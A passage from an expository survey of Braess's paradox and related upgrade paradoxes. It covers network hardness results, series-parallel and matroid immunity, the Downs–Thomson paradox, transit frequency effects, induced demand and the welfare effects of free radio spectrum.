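The damage spreads through seven links, *e*₀ to *e*₆. Each is free for up to one unit of traffic and jumps to a fixed cost just above that:

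| Link | *e*₀ | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | *e*₃ | *e*₄ | *e*₅ | *e*₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group that uses it at first** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Cost when overloaded** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

At first, each of these links carries one unit of traffic. The new link lets drivers in group 1 avoid a road with a delay of 1 by using *e*₀, and this overloads *e*₀. Some of group 2 then avoid *e*₀ by switching to *e*₁, which overloads *e*₁. Some of group 1 avoid *e*₁ by switching to *e*₂, and so on. Drivers keep switching to a link until its delay equals the total delay of the overloaded links it helps them avoid. For example, *e*₅ lets group 2 avoid *e*₀, *e*₂ and *e*₄, which have a total delay of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. In the end, drivers in group 2 have a delay of 1 + 1 + 3 + 8 = 13. Those in group 1 have a delay of 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 on the overloaded links, plus 1 on the road they were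 trying to avoid.

From *e*₃ on, each cost is the sum of the two before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence, so the costs grow by about 62% with each link in the chain. In a 48-node network of the same design, one new link raises the two groups' costs from 1 and 0 to 6,766 and 10,946. Lin and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of groups, the loss can't grow faster than exponentially with the size of the network.

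Losses this large require congestion to set in very abruptly. In the proof for the 20-node network, a link's travel time must reach its full value once traffic exceeds the limit by about 0.1%. If each link's travel time is a linear function of its traffic, the rise in total travel time is still capped at a third.

### Finding the links to close

A planner could look for harmful roads to close by computing the equilibrium for every combination of closures, but a network with only 50 links has about a quadrillion combinations. In a 1984 survey that Roughgarden quotes, Magnanti and Wong called the problem "essentially unsolved" in practice. Much of the early work had covered only very small networks or ignored congestion.

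Roughgarden showed that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, so most computer scientists believe no such method exists. With linear costs, leaving all the roads open gives a travel time at most 4/3 of the best that closures could achieve, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. The same is true of the factor *n*/2 for general costs. Lin and colleagues proved that with two or more groups of drivers, every efficient algorithm must sometimes miss the best result by a factor exponential in the size of the network.

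The proof for linear costs starts from a puzzle known to be NP-hard. A map of one-way streets has two starting points, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and two end points, *t*₁ and *t*₂. Is there a path from *s*₁ to *t*₁ and another from *s*₂ to *t*₂ that have no junction in common? Roughgarden turns any such map into a traffic network by making all its streets free and adding four links:

| New link | Cost |
|---|---|
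| S to *s*₁ | 1 |
| S to *s*₂ | *x* |
| *t*₁ to T | *x* |
| *t*₂ to T | 1 |

If the two separate paths exist, the planner can close every other street. Drivers then split evenly between two routes, each with travel time 1 + *x*, so the trip takes 3/2, as in Braess's network without the shortcut.

If no such paths exist, every set of closures leaves a travel time of at least 2. If the planner keeps both a path from *s*₁ to *t*₁ and one from *s*₂ to *t*₂, the two must meet. A driver can then enter by *s*₂, change paths at the meeting point and leave by *t*₁, which is Braess's shortcut again. Everyone does so, and the trip takes 1 + 1 = 2. If the planner keeps fewer connections, all drivers either share a congestible link or use only constant ones, and the trip still takes 2.

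An algorithm that always found a network with a travel time less than 4/3 times the best possible would find one with a time below 2 whenever the paths exist, and so would solve the puzzle. It is therefore NP-hard even to distinguish networks that no closure can improve from those with the worst possible Braess ratio.

### What planners can still find out

The hardness result applies to finding the best combination of closures in an arbitrary network. Checking whether one proposed road would do harm is much easier, since it takes only two equilibrium computations, with and without the road. Standard methods compute each equilibrium efficiently by minimising the Beckmann potential. Testing the closure of each existing link separately takes one further computation per link.

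Separate tests can miss the best combination, however, as the third Braess graph shows:

| Cross links open | Cost per driver |
|---|---|
| All three | 4 |
| The middle one and one other | 3 |
| The two outer ones | 2 |
| Any one | 2 |
| None | 1 |

A planner who always closed the most harmful link first would start with the middle one, which halves the cost from 4 to 2. Closing either of the remaining cross links alone would then leave the cost at 2, but closing both would halve it again to 1. After a handful of computations, the planner would still have achieved one of the two halvings, which is two thirds of the absolute reduction.

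Detection is also easier on some kinds of network than in the worst case. *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games*, by Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues, describes an earlier result for networks where travel time is linear in traffic and strictly increasing on all but a few links. An efficient algorithm can recognise which of these networks would reach the optimum under selfish driving if some links were closed. When travel time strictly increases on every link, the optimal traffic pattern is unique, so the algorithm can compute it, keep only the links it uses and check whether selfish drivers would stay in that pattern. This shortcut isn't available in Roughgarden's proof, which uses networks with many streets that take no time to travel.

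A second algorithm finds a nearly best set of links when the network has few routes and all of them are short. A small number of routes can approximate any traffic pattern, so the algorithm searches through every small collection of routes. But with 100 links and an error of 0.1 units of traffic per link, a "small" collection has a few hundred routes, so the search is only of theoretical interest.

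Planners can also test whether a layout could suffer from the paradox under some combination of travel times and traffic. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Detecting the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2016) gave the first efficient test for general networks of one-way links. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo, 2026) gives a version whose running time grows with the square of the number of links. It searches the network for a copy of Braess's four-junction pattern. When a link is closed, it reuses earlier results, so over a long series of closures the average update takes time proportional to the number of links. *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026) does the same for added links.

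A layout that passes this test cannot produce the paradox, whatever the travel times on its roads, and closing roads never changes that. A layout that fails would produce the paradox under some travel times, but not necessarily the actual ones. Planners then have to go back to comparing equilibria, which requires reliable estimates of demand and of how each road slows down as traffic increases. Moreira and Zverovich mention a 2019 method of checking for the paradox when a city is considering a no-car zone, where the candidate closures have already been proposed.

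### When only the worst link matters

A stream of data can move only as fast as the slowest link on its route. In bottleneck routing, users therefore compare routes by their highest link cost instead of the sum of their link costs, and the social cost is the highest cost of any link in use.

Fotakis and colleagues illustrate the paradox with Braess's layout, one unit of traffic and a cost of *x* on all five links. If everyone takes the shortcut route, S–A–B–T, each link on it costs 1. Both old routes include one of these links, so their bottleneck cost is also 1 and nobody gains by switching. Without the shortcut, traffic splits evenly and the bottleneck cost is 1/2. The shortcut therefore doubles the bottleneck cost, although a new link is harmless in ordinary routing with such proportional costs.

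The even split is still an equilibrium when the shortcut is open. Fotakis and colleagues note that every bottleneck game of this kind has an optimal equilibrium. An upgrade can therefore worsen the worst equilibrium but never the best one. The bad equilibrium in the example is also fragile. Users reach B through A at a cost of 1, even though the direct link from S to B is empty, because they will face a cost of 1 after B anyway. If a few of them took the direct link, the link from S to A would cost less than 1, and others would gain by going straight from A to T. Fotakis and colleagues prove that the paradox disappears if users always reach each junction on their route at the lowest possible bottleneck cost.

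Detection, however, is harder than for road traffic. Even when every cost is proportional to traffic, it is NP-hard to recognise the networks that closing links could bring to the optimum. Fotakis and colleagues prove this with another version of the two-paths puzzle, in which the best achievable costs differ by a factor of 4/3. They then replace most links with copies of the whole network. Each round multiplies the gap by 4/3 and the number of nodes by about 8. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of about *n*^0.121 of the best, again unless NP-hard problems are easy. That factor grows slowly with the number of nodes, *n*, to about 2.3 for a thousand nodes and 5.3 for a million.

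The simple check for a single new link is also less useful in bottleneck games. These games can have many equilibria, some worse than others, and Fotakis and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute the worst one, even for an existing network.

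## Which systems can never be hurt by an upgrade?

In some systems, no upgrade can do harm, so planners don't need to compare equilibria before and after an upgrade. This may be because of the layout of the roads, the way users combine resources, or the form of the cost functions.

### Roads joined end to end or side by side

A network is series-parallel if it can be built from single roads by repeatedly joining two pieces either end to end, so that all traffic passes through both, or side by side, so that they share a start and a destination. Pigou's two roads are series-parallel, and so are Braess's two original routes, each of which is a pair of roads joined end to end. Braess's full network, with the shortcut, is not. Equivalently, a network is series-parallel if no two routes could use the same road in opposite directions, even if every road were open both ways. Braess's full network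 fails this test because the routes S–A–B–T and S–B–A–T cross the shortcut in opposite directions.

Milchtaich proved that, when all users are identical and travel between the same two places, series-parallel networks are the only ones in which Braess's paradox cannot occur, whatever the cost functions. Every other network has Braess's network embedded in it, meaning that it can be built from Braess's network by adding roads, placing new junctions on existing roads and extending the two ends. Murchland had asserted in 1970, without proof, that closing roads in a series-parallel network never helps.

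Half of the theorem is easy to see. If a network contains Braess's network, one can choose travel times that reproduce the paradox there and make the other roads too slow for anyone to use.

Suppose a planner adds one road to the textbook example, where there are two routes and the trip takes 3/2. The road could connect any of six pairs of places, and it would break the series-parallel structure only if it connected A and B. A second road from S to A that also takes *x*, for example, draws two thirds of the drivers to that side and cuts everyone's trip to 4/3. A direct road from S to T is safe even in networks that are not series-parallel. Lu and Miller explain that the drivers who take it leave less traffic on the other roads, and less traffic never lengthens the trip at equilibrium.

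### Why the layout protects drivers

The other half of Milchtaich's proof is that a series-parallel network always has a route whose roads all carried some traffic before the upgrade, and at least as much as they carry afterwards. Two pieces side by side share a fixed total, so they can't both have gained traffic. Two pieces end to end each carry the whole total, so one can find a suitable route through each and join them. Repeating this argument down to single roads gives the complete route.

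Before the upgrade, drivers were using every road on this route, so each road lay on a fastest route. In a series-parallel network, a route made up entirely of such roads is itself a fastest route. After the upgrade, none of its roads has more traffic or a higher cost function, so the route takes no longer than before. Drivers at equilibrium always take a fastest route, so nobody's trip has lengthened.

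In Braess's network, every route contains a road that becomes busier when the shortcut opens. Traffic falls only on the roads from S to B and from A to T, where it drops from three units to two, and no route contains both of these roads.

Fotakis and colleagues proved that series-parallel networks are also the largest safe class in bottleneck routing.

### A safe network can still be wasteful

No upgrade harms the users of a series-parallel network, but they may still do much worse than they could. Milchtaich's example is a seaside town with two beaches, where visitors choose a beach on Saturday and again on Sunday. A day costs each visitor 2*x* at the North Beach and 2 + *x* at the South Beach, which is longer but farther away, where *x* is the fraction of visitors at that beach. The North Beach is never the worse choice, so everyone goes there on both days, at a total cost of 2 + 2 = 4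 each. If half the visitors went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each visitor's total cost would be only 1 + 2½ = 3½.

This network is series-parallel because it has two options side by side for Saturday, joined end to end with two for Sunday. By Milchtaich's theorem, closing a beach or raising its cost for everyone can't lower the visitors' cost. A rule against going north on both days would lower it from 4 to 3½, so lifting that rule would be an upgrade that hurts everyone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its links. A ban on a particular combination of links breaks that assumption, as does a ban on turning from one road into another.

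Milchtaich also identified the networks where users can never all gain by rearranging themselves. They are the networks with linearly independent routes, in which every route has a link that no other route uses. The beach network fails this test because each of its four links belongs to two of the four possible weekends. Any network that passes can be built by joining pieces side by side and end to end, provided that at least one of any two pieces joined end to end is a single road. Pigou's two roads pass. Average travel time there is lower at the optimum than at equilibrium, but drivers on the long road still take an hour, so not everyone gains.

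### When users differ

Milchtaich proved that, when users have different costs, an upgrade can make all of them worse off for some cost functions exactly when the routes are not linearly independent. For example, suppose half the visitors hold a North Beach pass for Saturday only and the other half hold one for Sunday only. Each group uses its pass and goes south on the other day, so each person's cost is 3½. If the town then makes all the passes valid on both days, everyone goes north on both days and each person's cost rises to 4.

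Even when routes are linearly independent, an upgrade can hurt some users. Suppose trucks can use only one of two parallel roads. If that road becomes faster for cars but not for trucks, cars may switch to it and slow the trucks down.

The results also assume very many users. Two people who prefer different roads and hate sharing can each get stuck on the road the other prefers, because moving alone would mean sharing. If each could previously use only the road they preferred, opening both roads to both people has made the worst equilibrium worse.

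### When queues build up over time

Series-parallel networks also lose some of their protection when traffic isn't steady. In a standard model by the economist William Vickrey, each road has a fixed capacity, and a queue grows whenever drivers arrive faster than the road can take them. *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity in Flows Over Time* (Chen, Deng and Wang, 2026) identified the networks in which closing roads can never reduce the longest delay any driver suffers. Roads may merge anywhere in these networks, but they may branch only at the origin or at a junction that every driver passes through. *Braess's Paradox for Flows Over Time* (2010) had already shown that a network is safe if its roads both branch and merge only at such places.

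A small network shows the difference from steady traffic. One road leads from S to a junction, two roads lead from the junction to T, and a fourth goes directly from S to T. The network is series-parallel, but drivers on the direct road bypass the junction where the others choose between two roads, so the paradox occurs for some capacities and travel times. It could not occur if every road ran the other way.

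### Choices that change by single swaps

In many shared systems other than road networks, users choose sets of resources, for example when they rent servers, join queues or build cable networks. Fujishige and colleagues found that an upgrade cannot hurt users if the sets they can choose from are the bases of a matroid.

Suppose every customer must store data in any two of three data centres. All the permitted sets are the same size, and a customer can get from any one to any other by single swaps. In general, permitted sets are the bases of a matroid if, for any two of them, *X* and *Y*, each item in *X* but not in *Y* can be replaced by some item in *Y* but not in *X* to give another permitted set. Choosing one queue from a list also meets this condition. So does connecting a group of offices with as few cables as possible, because a company that removes one cable can always reconnect the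 offices with some cable from any other such plan.

Suppose each customer uses two of three data centres, and each centre costs a customer an amount equal to the share of customers who use it. At equilibrium, two thirds of the customers use each centre, and everyone pays 4/3. An upgrade then halves the cost of one centre at every level of use. Everyone now uses that centre, half the customers use each of the others, and all three centres cost 1/2. Each customer's total falls to 1, and the two centres without an upgrade also become cheaper because fewer customers use them.

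The swaps explain why no centre can become more expensive. Suppose that some resource *e* did cost more after an upgrade. Its cost function hasn't risen, so more people must be using it. The matroid property then guarantees another resource, *f*, with fewer users than before, such that some users could have swapped *f* for *e* before the upgrade and some could swap *e* for *f* now. None of them wanted to swap, so *f* cost no more than *e* before, and *e* costs no more than *f* now. Since *f* has fewer users and no higher cost function, it costs no more than it used to. Together these facts give

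$$c_f^{\text{old}}\le c_e^{\text{old}}<c_e^{\text{new}}\le c_f^{\text{new}}\le c_f^{\text{old}},$$

which is impossible.

The result also holds for several groups of users with different permitted sets, and a fall in demand can't raise any cost either. With only a few players, it still holds for the equilibria that minimise the potential function. Drivers' routes usually don't have the matroid property. For example, a driver who takes Braess's shortcut replaces one link, from A to T, with two, from A to B and B to T.

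Fujishige and colleagues also proved converses. If upgrades and falls in demand can never raise the cost of any resource, whatever the cost functions, then each group's choices must be the bases of a matroid, ignoring choices that contain a smaller permitted set. The converse for users' own costs needs further conditions, because a user's total cost can fall even when the cost of one resource rises. If there are at least two groups, every choice uses at least one resource, and upgrades and falls in demand can never raise a user's total cost however the groups' resources overlap, then every group's choices must again be the bases of a matroid.

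Otherwise, an upgrade can do harm, as in a small road network where two groups of drivers, each half a unit of traffic, are heading for the same place. Group 2 has a road that takes *x*, the amount of traffic on it. Group 1 has its own road, which takes 1, and a connecting road, which takes 3, to the start of group 2's road. At first each group uses its own road, and group 2's trip takes 1/2. If an upgrade cuts the connecting road's time to 0, all of group 1 switches to group 2's road, and everyone's trip takes 1. Group 1 gains nothing, group 2's trip takes twice as long, and total travel time rises from 3/4 to 1.

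Without group 2, the same layout would be safe. Group 1 chooses between one road and two roads joined end to end, which is a series-parallel network, although its choices differ in size and so can't be the bases of a matroid. The overlap between groups therefore affects whether a layout is safe. Fujishige and colleagues left open which systems are safe when the overlap is fixed, and Chen and colleagues settled this in November 2026 in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*.

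Their test examines every set of choices that could tie for cheapest at some positive prices. For a single group, each set gets a table of which resources each choice uses, plus a column of ones. The group is safe exactly when the linear relations among the columns have an algebraic form of series-parallel structure in every such table. With several groups, the test also tracks how each group's demand affects the shared resources. The test confirms that matroid bases are safe and that the series-parallel rule holds for networks of one-way roads without loops. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in any system that fails the test, harm can occur even when costs are linear and the upgrade only cuts the fixed part of one resource's cost, so considering only upgrades of that kind is enough to identify every unsafe system.

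### Costs that are powers of the same degree

Some cost functions make every layout safe, such as costs proportional to traffic with no fixed part. The same argument works whenever each link costs α*x*^β, where α may differ between links but β is the same for all. A link with traffic *x* then adds α*x*^(β+1) to the social cost and α*x*^(β+1)/(β + 1) to the potential. The social cost is therefore β + 1 times the potential, so selfish users reach the optimum, and an upgrade can't raise their total cost as long as the new costs have the same form. Milchtaich explains that a user who changes route changes their own cost and the social cost in proportion.

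With such costs, adding a shortcut does no harm even in Braess's layout. Let the links from S to A and from B to T take time *x*, and the links from A to T and from S to B take 4*x*, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using the link. Without a shortcut, half the drivers use each route and the trip takes 2.5. Adding a shortcut from A to B that takes no time draws 60% of drivers and cuts everyone's trip to 1.6.

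Real roads rarely qualify for this guarantee, because even an empty road takes time to drive. That fixed time is a term of degree 0, while the delay from traffic has a higher degree, so the road's travel time mixes two degrees, as in Braess's network. The guarantee also covers only the total travel time, so when groups make different trips, an upgrade can still make one group's trips longer.

### Which new links can do harm in a street grid?

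Even a two-block grid contains Braess's network, so Milchtaich's theorem doesn't rule out harm in most street grids. In 2026, Lu and Miller worked out which added links can do harm if all the streets are alike. In their model, traffic crosses a rectangular grid from one corner to the opposite one, along one-way streets that all lead towards the exit. The travel time is *ax* + *b* on every street and *cx* + *d* on the new link.

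A link from *u* to *v* can increase travel time for some nonnegative values of *b*, *c* and *d* exactly when, in the original grid, there are fewer blocks left to drive from *v* than from *u* but more congestion delay ahead. Drivers then take the link to save blocks but run into heavier congestion. Lu and Miller compute the congestion delays by treating the streets as identical electrical resistors, with the delay between two junctions as the voltage drop. A link that goes forward, or forward and sideways towards the exit, always leads to a point with less congestion ahead, so it is safe. Only links that go forward along one axis and back along the other can do harm.

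The smallest effects are easy to calculate from their formulas. In one example, the grid is two blocks wide and four long, and a street takes 30 seconds when empty and would take 100 seconds more if it carried all the traffic. A new link that takes no time to cross runs from a point two blocks along the side where drivers enter to a point one block along the opposite side. Before it opens, a driver at its start has four blocks and 112 seconds of congestion delay left, or 232 seconds in total. A driver at its end has three blocks and 123 seconds of delay left, or 213 seconds in total. Once the link opens, 18% of drivers use it, and everyone's trip lengthens from 385.7 to 387.8 seconds. If traffic were more than about 2.6 times as heavy, the extra congestion would outweigh the saved block, and nobody would use the link.

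Only 2 of the 166 possible links in this grid can do harm. Lu and Miller counted such links in every grid of up to 100 by 100 blocks:

| Grid | Share of possible links that can do harm |
|---|---|
| Square, smaller than 7 × 7 | 0 |
| 2 × 4 | 1.2% |
| 10 × 22 | 3.5% |
| 52 × 100 (the highest share) | 4.1% |
| 100 × 100 | 1.5% |

These shares include every link that does harm under some set of travel times, so the share that does harm under any particular set may be lower. Lu and Miller also proved that one new link can lengthen trips by at most about 21% in a square grid. The limit approaches the usual third for long, thin grids. They don't know whether any link comes close to these limits, but the most harmful link must take no time to travel.

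## Can an upgrade backfire through the response of firms and operators?

A railway beside a road has the same layout as Pigou's two roads, but Milchtaich's theorem may not protect its users from a harmful upgrade, because the theorem assumes that extra users never make a route faster. On a railway they often do, because with more passengers the operator can afford to run more trains, which shortens everyone's wait. A wider road that draws passengers away can therefore slow the railway down. Unlike the harm from new routes described so far, this harm depends on how a firm or public operator changes its service or prices after the upgrade.

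### A wider road and a slower railway

Anthony Downs suggested in 1962 that wider roads may not relieve congestion. J. M. Thomson added in 1977 that they can leave both drivers and rail passengers worse off (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017, *Overcoming the Downs-Thomson Paradox by transit subsidy policies*). This outcome is now called the Downs–Thomson paradox.

Suppose commuters choose between a road and a railway, and a share *x* of them drive. The road takes 10 + 20*x*/*K* minutes, where *K* is its capacity. The railway takes 30 + 10*x* minutes, because the operator runs fewer trains as passengers leave. With *K* = 0.5, two thirds of commuters drive, and both journeys take 36.7 minutes.

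The city then widens the road to *K* = 0.6. At first, the drive takes 32.2 minutes, so rail passengers switch to driving until the drive takes 36.7 minutes again, with 80% of commuters on the road. If the timetable stayed the same, the change would end there, with nobody better or worse off. But the railway has lost 40% of its passengers, so the operator cuts trains until the rail journey takes 38 minutes. More passengers leave, and the operator cuts again. This continues until 86% of commuters drive and everyone travels for 38.6 minutes.

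A planner would have sent far fewer people by road, 17% before the widening and 21% after it, and the widening would then have cut the average journey from 29.2 to 28.9 minutes. A commuter who switches to driving slows the other drivers and makes the remaining passengers wait longer, but considers neither effect.

| Road capacity *K* | Share driving at equilibrium | Equilibrium (minutes) | Optimum (minutes) |
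|---|---|---|---|
| No road | 0% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 36.7 | 29.2 |
| 0.6 | 86% | 38.6 | 28.9 |
| 2/3 | 100% | 40.0 | 28.8 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 36.7 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 30.0 | 27.5 |

As the road's capacity grows, journeys get longer until the last passenger leaves the railway, at *K* = 2/3. After that, more capacity helps, but commuters do better than they would with no road only once capacity exceeds 1. The usual cap for linear travel times doesn't apply, because the railway's travel time falls as its ridership rises. If an empty railway took 30 + *a* minutes instead of 40, building a road could lengthen journeys from 30 minutes to as much as 30 + *a*, however large *a* is.

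If some commuters use each mode, driving takes exactly as long as taking the train. Mogridge (1997), in *The self-defeating nature of urban road capacity policy*, concluded that faster journeys in congested towns require better public transport. His sample calculations suggested that improving it could more than double average journey speeds in central London. Downs later argued that road and rail speeds are linked only where most rush-hour commuters use rapid transit with its own right of way, such as in central London.

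### Why the operator's goal matters

*The Downs-Thomson Paradox with Responsive Transit Service* (Zhang, Yang and Liu, 2014) compares two kinds of operator that can change both fares and train frequency. The first keeps travellers' costs, in time and money, as low as it can while breaking even. It already provides the best service that fares can fund, so when it loses passengers it has to run fewer trains or charge more. With this operator, widening the road always makes travellers worse off, as long as some still take the train.

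With the other operator, which maximises profit, the paradox never occurs. This operator starts with a poor service, so when the road is widened it can win passengers back by improving the service or cutting fares. Travellers gain from the wider road and the operator's profit falls. But in Zhang and colleagues' numerical example, travellers' costs are still much lower under the break-even operator, even though a wider road raises them. The profit-maximising fare in that example starts at about HK$1,200, partly because the model doesn't let commuters stay at home.

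These results assume that commuters care only about total cost, not which mode they use. Zhang, Lindsey and Yang (2016), in *The Downs–Thomson paradox with imperfect mode substitutes and alternative transit administration regimes*, dropped that assumption. A break-even operator's service still gets worse when the road expands, but travellers don't always lose. In their calculations, the paradox occurred only when commuters saw car and train trips as nearly perfect substitutes. It can't occur if the operator maximises the welfare of the whole system and doesn't have to cover its costs. Real operators may also respond less than the theory assumes. In the experiment in *Downs-Thomson paradox and public transit capacity choice in the laboratory*, operators kept more capacity than the model predicted.

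Pandey and Lehe (2024), in *Congestive mode-switching and economies of scale on a bus route*, found, however, that the paradox can't occur in their model, where buses share the road with cars. A better road helps buses even more than cars, because each bus completes its route sooner and the same fleet can provide more frequent service.

Shared driverless cars could bring the problem back, even though they use the same road as private cars. In Satsukawa and Takayama's *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025), the provider has a fixed cost, such as the price of its fleet. If regulators set the fare equal to the average cost, each rider pays a share of that fixed cost. Expanding the road can then draw some riders back to their own cars, which raises the fare for the rest and can raise overall commuting costs. A fare that covered only the extra cost of each rider would not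 rise this way, but the provider would lose money.

### A direct train that lengthens the wait

A new public transport line can have a similar effect. *Do new transit lines necessarily improve user cost in the transit system?* (Kilani, de Palma and Proost, 2015) considers a line from A to B and another from B to C. People travelling from A to C must change at B until a second operator opens a direct line.

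Each operator chooses the frequency that minimises its running costs plus its passengers' time costs. The best frequency grows with the square root of the number of passengers, a rule that Herbert Mohring published in 1972. Suppose that 100 people make each of the three trips, that the direct ride takes as long as the two separate rides together, and that each line at first has 200 passengers and an average wait of 7.1 minutes. Those going from A to C wait twice, 14.1 minutes in total.

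When the direct line opens, each line has 100 passengers and the average wait is 10 minutes. Through passengers each wait 4.1 minutes less, but passengers in the other two groups each wait 2.9 minutes more. The total wait and the running costs both rise by 6%. A single operator in charge of all three lines would take the losses on the old lines into account and wouldn't run the direct service.

### Why extra traffic is not the same as harm

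New roads often fill with trips that people would not otherwise have made, an effect known as induced demand. In *The fundamental law of road congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) found that driving in US metropolitan areas rises roughly in proportion to the total length of interstate lanes. They concluded that new roads are unlikely to relieve congestion.

Travellers can still benefit from these roads. Suppose that a trip takes 30 minutes and a wider road would cut it to 20 if traffic stayed the same. If extra trips then bring the time up to 23 minutes, the original drivers still save 7 minutes, and the new ones gain too, since otherwise they would have stayed at home. Even if extra traffic cancelled the whole time saving, the original drivers would be no worse off. The road may still be a poor use of money, and people who live near it may suffer from the noise and pollution.

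In the Downs–Thomson example, by contrast, the number of trips is fixed, and every trip gets slower. Planners can't distinguish the two effects from a traffic count alone, because the road gets busier in both. They also need to know whether the new drivers came from public transport and what happened to the service they left.

Duranton and Turner found no evidence that more public transport changes how much people drive, which casts doubt on Mogridge's remedy for roads in US cities. In *The fundamental law of road congestion and its implications for transportation policy*, Turner writes that it "remains unresolved" whether other benefits justify the cost of expanding roads. He expects congestion charges to reduce traffic, because how much people drive depends strongly on the price of driving.

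### When free spectrum makes a provider raise its price

In the market for mobile data, the prices firms charge can make an upgrade harmful. Regulators license some radio frequencies to a single provider and leave others, such as those used by Wi-Fi, open to any company or device that follows certain rules. Opening more frequencies to everyone adds capacity and lets new firms compete. But *The Cost of Free Spectrum* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) showed that it can lower total welfare, measured as customers' gains plus providers' revenue.

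In their model, each licensed provider sets a price for service on its own band. Each band also has a congestion cost that rises with its number of users, and customers choose the service with the lowest sum of price and congestion cost. The free band gets congested too, but competition keeps the price of service on it at zero. All its users get the same quality, so any company that charged would lose its customers to a slightly cheaper rival.

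Suppose there is one licensed provider and one unit of customers, who each value the service at 1. When *x* customers use the licensed band, each bears a congestion cost of *x*. The provider earns most by charging 0.50 and serving half the customers. Those customers also bear a congestion cost of 0.50 each, so they gain nothing overall, and total welfare is the provider's revenue of 0.25.

The regulator now opens a free band with 71% of the licensed band's capacity. If the provider kept its price at 0.50, it would retain 38% of the customers and earn 0.19. It earns more, 0.21, by raising the price to 0.71 and keeping 29% of them. The departing customers crowd the free band until service there is worth nothing to them. This protects the provider, because its remaining customers have nothing better to switch to. To win customers back, it would have to cut its price sharply, because each returning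 customer would make the free band less crowded and more attractive.

The upgrade lowers total welfare from 0.25 to 0.21, while the optimum rises from 0.25 to 0.43. Customers gain nothing either before or after the upgrade, so the provider bears the whole loss. Its revenue drops even though it has chosen the most profitable price.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that such a loss can occur whenever these conditions hold:

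- One licensed provider initially serves only some of the customers, who all value the service equally.
- Each band's congestion cost rises in a straight line with its number of users.
- Neither band is so good that it would be the cheaper choice, before any charge, even with every customer on it and the other band empty.

As the free band grows from zero, welfare at first stays the same, because new customers join until congestion cancels out their gains. Once everyone has service, welfare falls, and it starts to rise only when the free band is large enough to force down the sum of price and congestion cost. In the example, the fall begins when the free band has 50% of the licensed band's capacity, and welfare is back at its old level at 77%. If customers value the service at nearly 2 instead of 1, welfare can fall to about 62% of its original level. (The main text of the paper gives this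 as a fall of 62%, but the calculation in its appendix shows a fall of 38%.)

Customers can also lose if some mind delays more than others. A provider that had served both groups may suddenly raise its price and keep only the customers who care most about speed. Those customers then pay more, and the rest crowd onto the free band.

### Two providers and a crowded free band

The authors also give an example with two licensed providers. Their bands each have a capacity of 1, and customers differ in how much they value the service. When *q* customers have service, the next one values it at 1 − 4*q*. The regulator can open a band with a capacity of 0.15 to everyone or divide it equally between the providers. Solving the model for each case gives these results:

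| | No new band | Free to everyone | Divided between providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price of licensed service** | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.159 |
| **Congestion cost on licensed bands** | 0.093 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| **Congestion cost on the free band** | – | 0.220 | – |
| **Customers served** | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.188 |
| **Customers' total gain** | 0.0686 | 0.0761 | 0.0710 |
| **Providers' revenue** | 0.0309 | 0.0225 | 0.0299 |
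| **Total welfare** | 0.0995 | 0.0986 | 0.1009 |

The free band lowers welfare by about 1%, although it raises the optimum a planner could achieve from 0.1000 to 0.1014. This time the licensed providers cut their prices rather than raising them, because each now competes with the free band as well as with the other provider. The harm comes from congestion in the free band, which customers keep joining until its congestion is as bad for them as the price and congestion of a licensed service combined. Congestion reduces total welfare, whereas a price only transfers money from customers to providers.

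Dividing the band raises welfare by about 1.5%. The providers' prices stop the extra capacity from filling up, so congestion falls for everyone with the service. Competition between the providers also passes some of the benefit on to customers through lower prices. Customers would still prefer the free band, which gives them a larger total gain at the providers' expense. A regulator who cares mainly about customers could therefore reasonably choose the free band, even though it produces lower total welfare.

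Nguyen and colleagues note that their results apply to free frequencies that compete directly with licensed services and are easily congested. Free spectrum is less likely to do harm in rural areas, where demand is low, and it may lead to new uses that the model leaves out. *The impact of bundling licensed and unlicensed wireless service* (2018) studies providers that sell access to both licensed and free spectrum at a single price, and finds that this raises welfare in some cases.

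### Which response does the harm?

One way to find the source of the harm is to recalculate each example with the operator's timetable or the providers' prices held fixed, while users remain free to switch:

| Upgrade | Before | After, with timetable or prices fixed | After operators or providers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider road beside a railway (journey time, lower is better) | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
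| Free band, one provider (welfare, higher is better) | 0.250 | 0.311 | 0.207 |
| Free band, two providers (welfare, higher is better) | 0.0995 | 0.0971 | 0.0986 |

The railway operator's service cuts cause the whole loss. Wang and colleagues work out when subsidies, funded by the government or road tolls, would prevent it. But a subsidy that only preserved the old timetable would leave journeys at 36.7 minutes, so the city would pay for a wider road and a subsidy without saving commuters any time.

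With one spectrum provider, the price rise turns a welfare gain into a loss. A rule that kept the price at 0.50 would let welfare rise to 0.31. Licensing the new band to the same provider would raise it further, to the optimum of 0.43, but the provider would keep all of that welfare.

With two providers, a price freeze would make matters worse, because it would prevent the price cuts that draw some customers back from the crowded free band. The remedy in this case is to limit crowding, either by dividing the band between the providers or by selling a limited number of permits to use it.

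## Can better predictions or information make people worse off?

A more accurate ranking or a fuller map is an upgrade in the same sense as a new road. It can't lower the optimum, because a planner could tell everyone to act as if they didn't have it. But people who choose for themselves will use it whenever it helps them, even if this leaves others worse off.

### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

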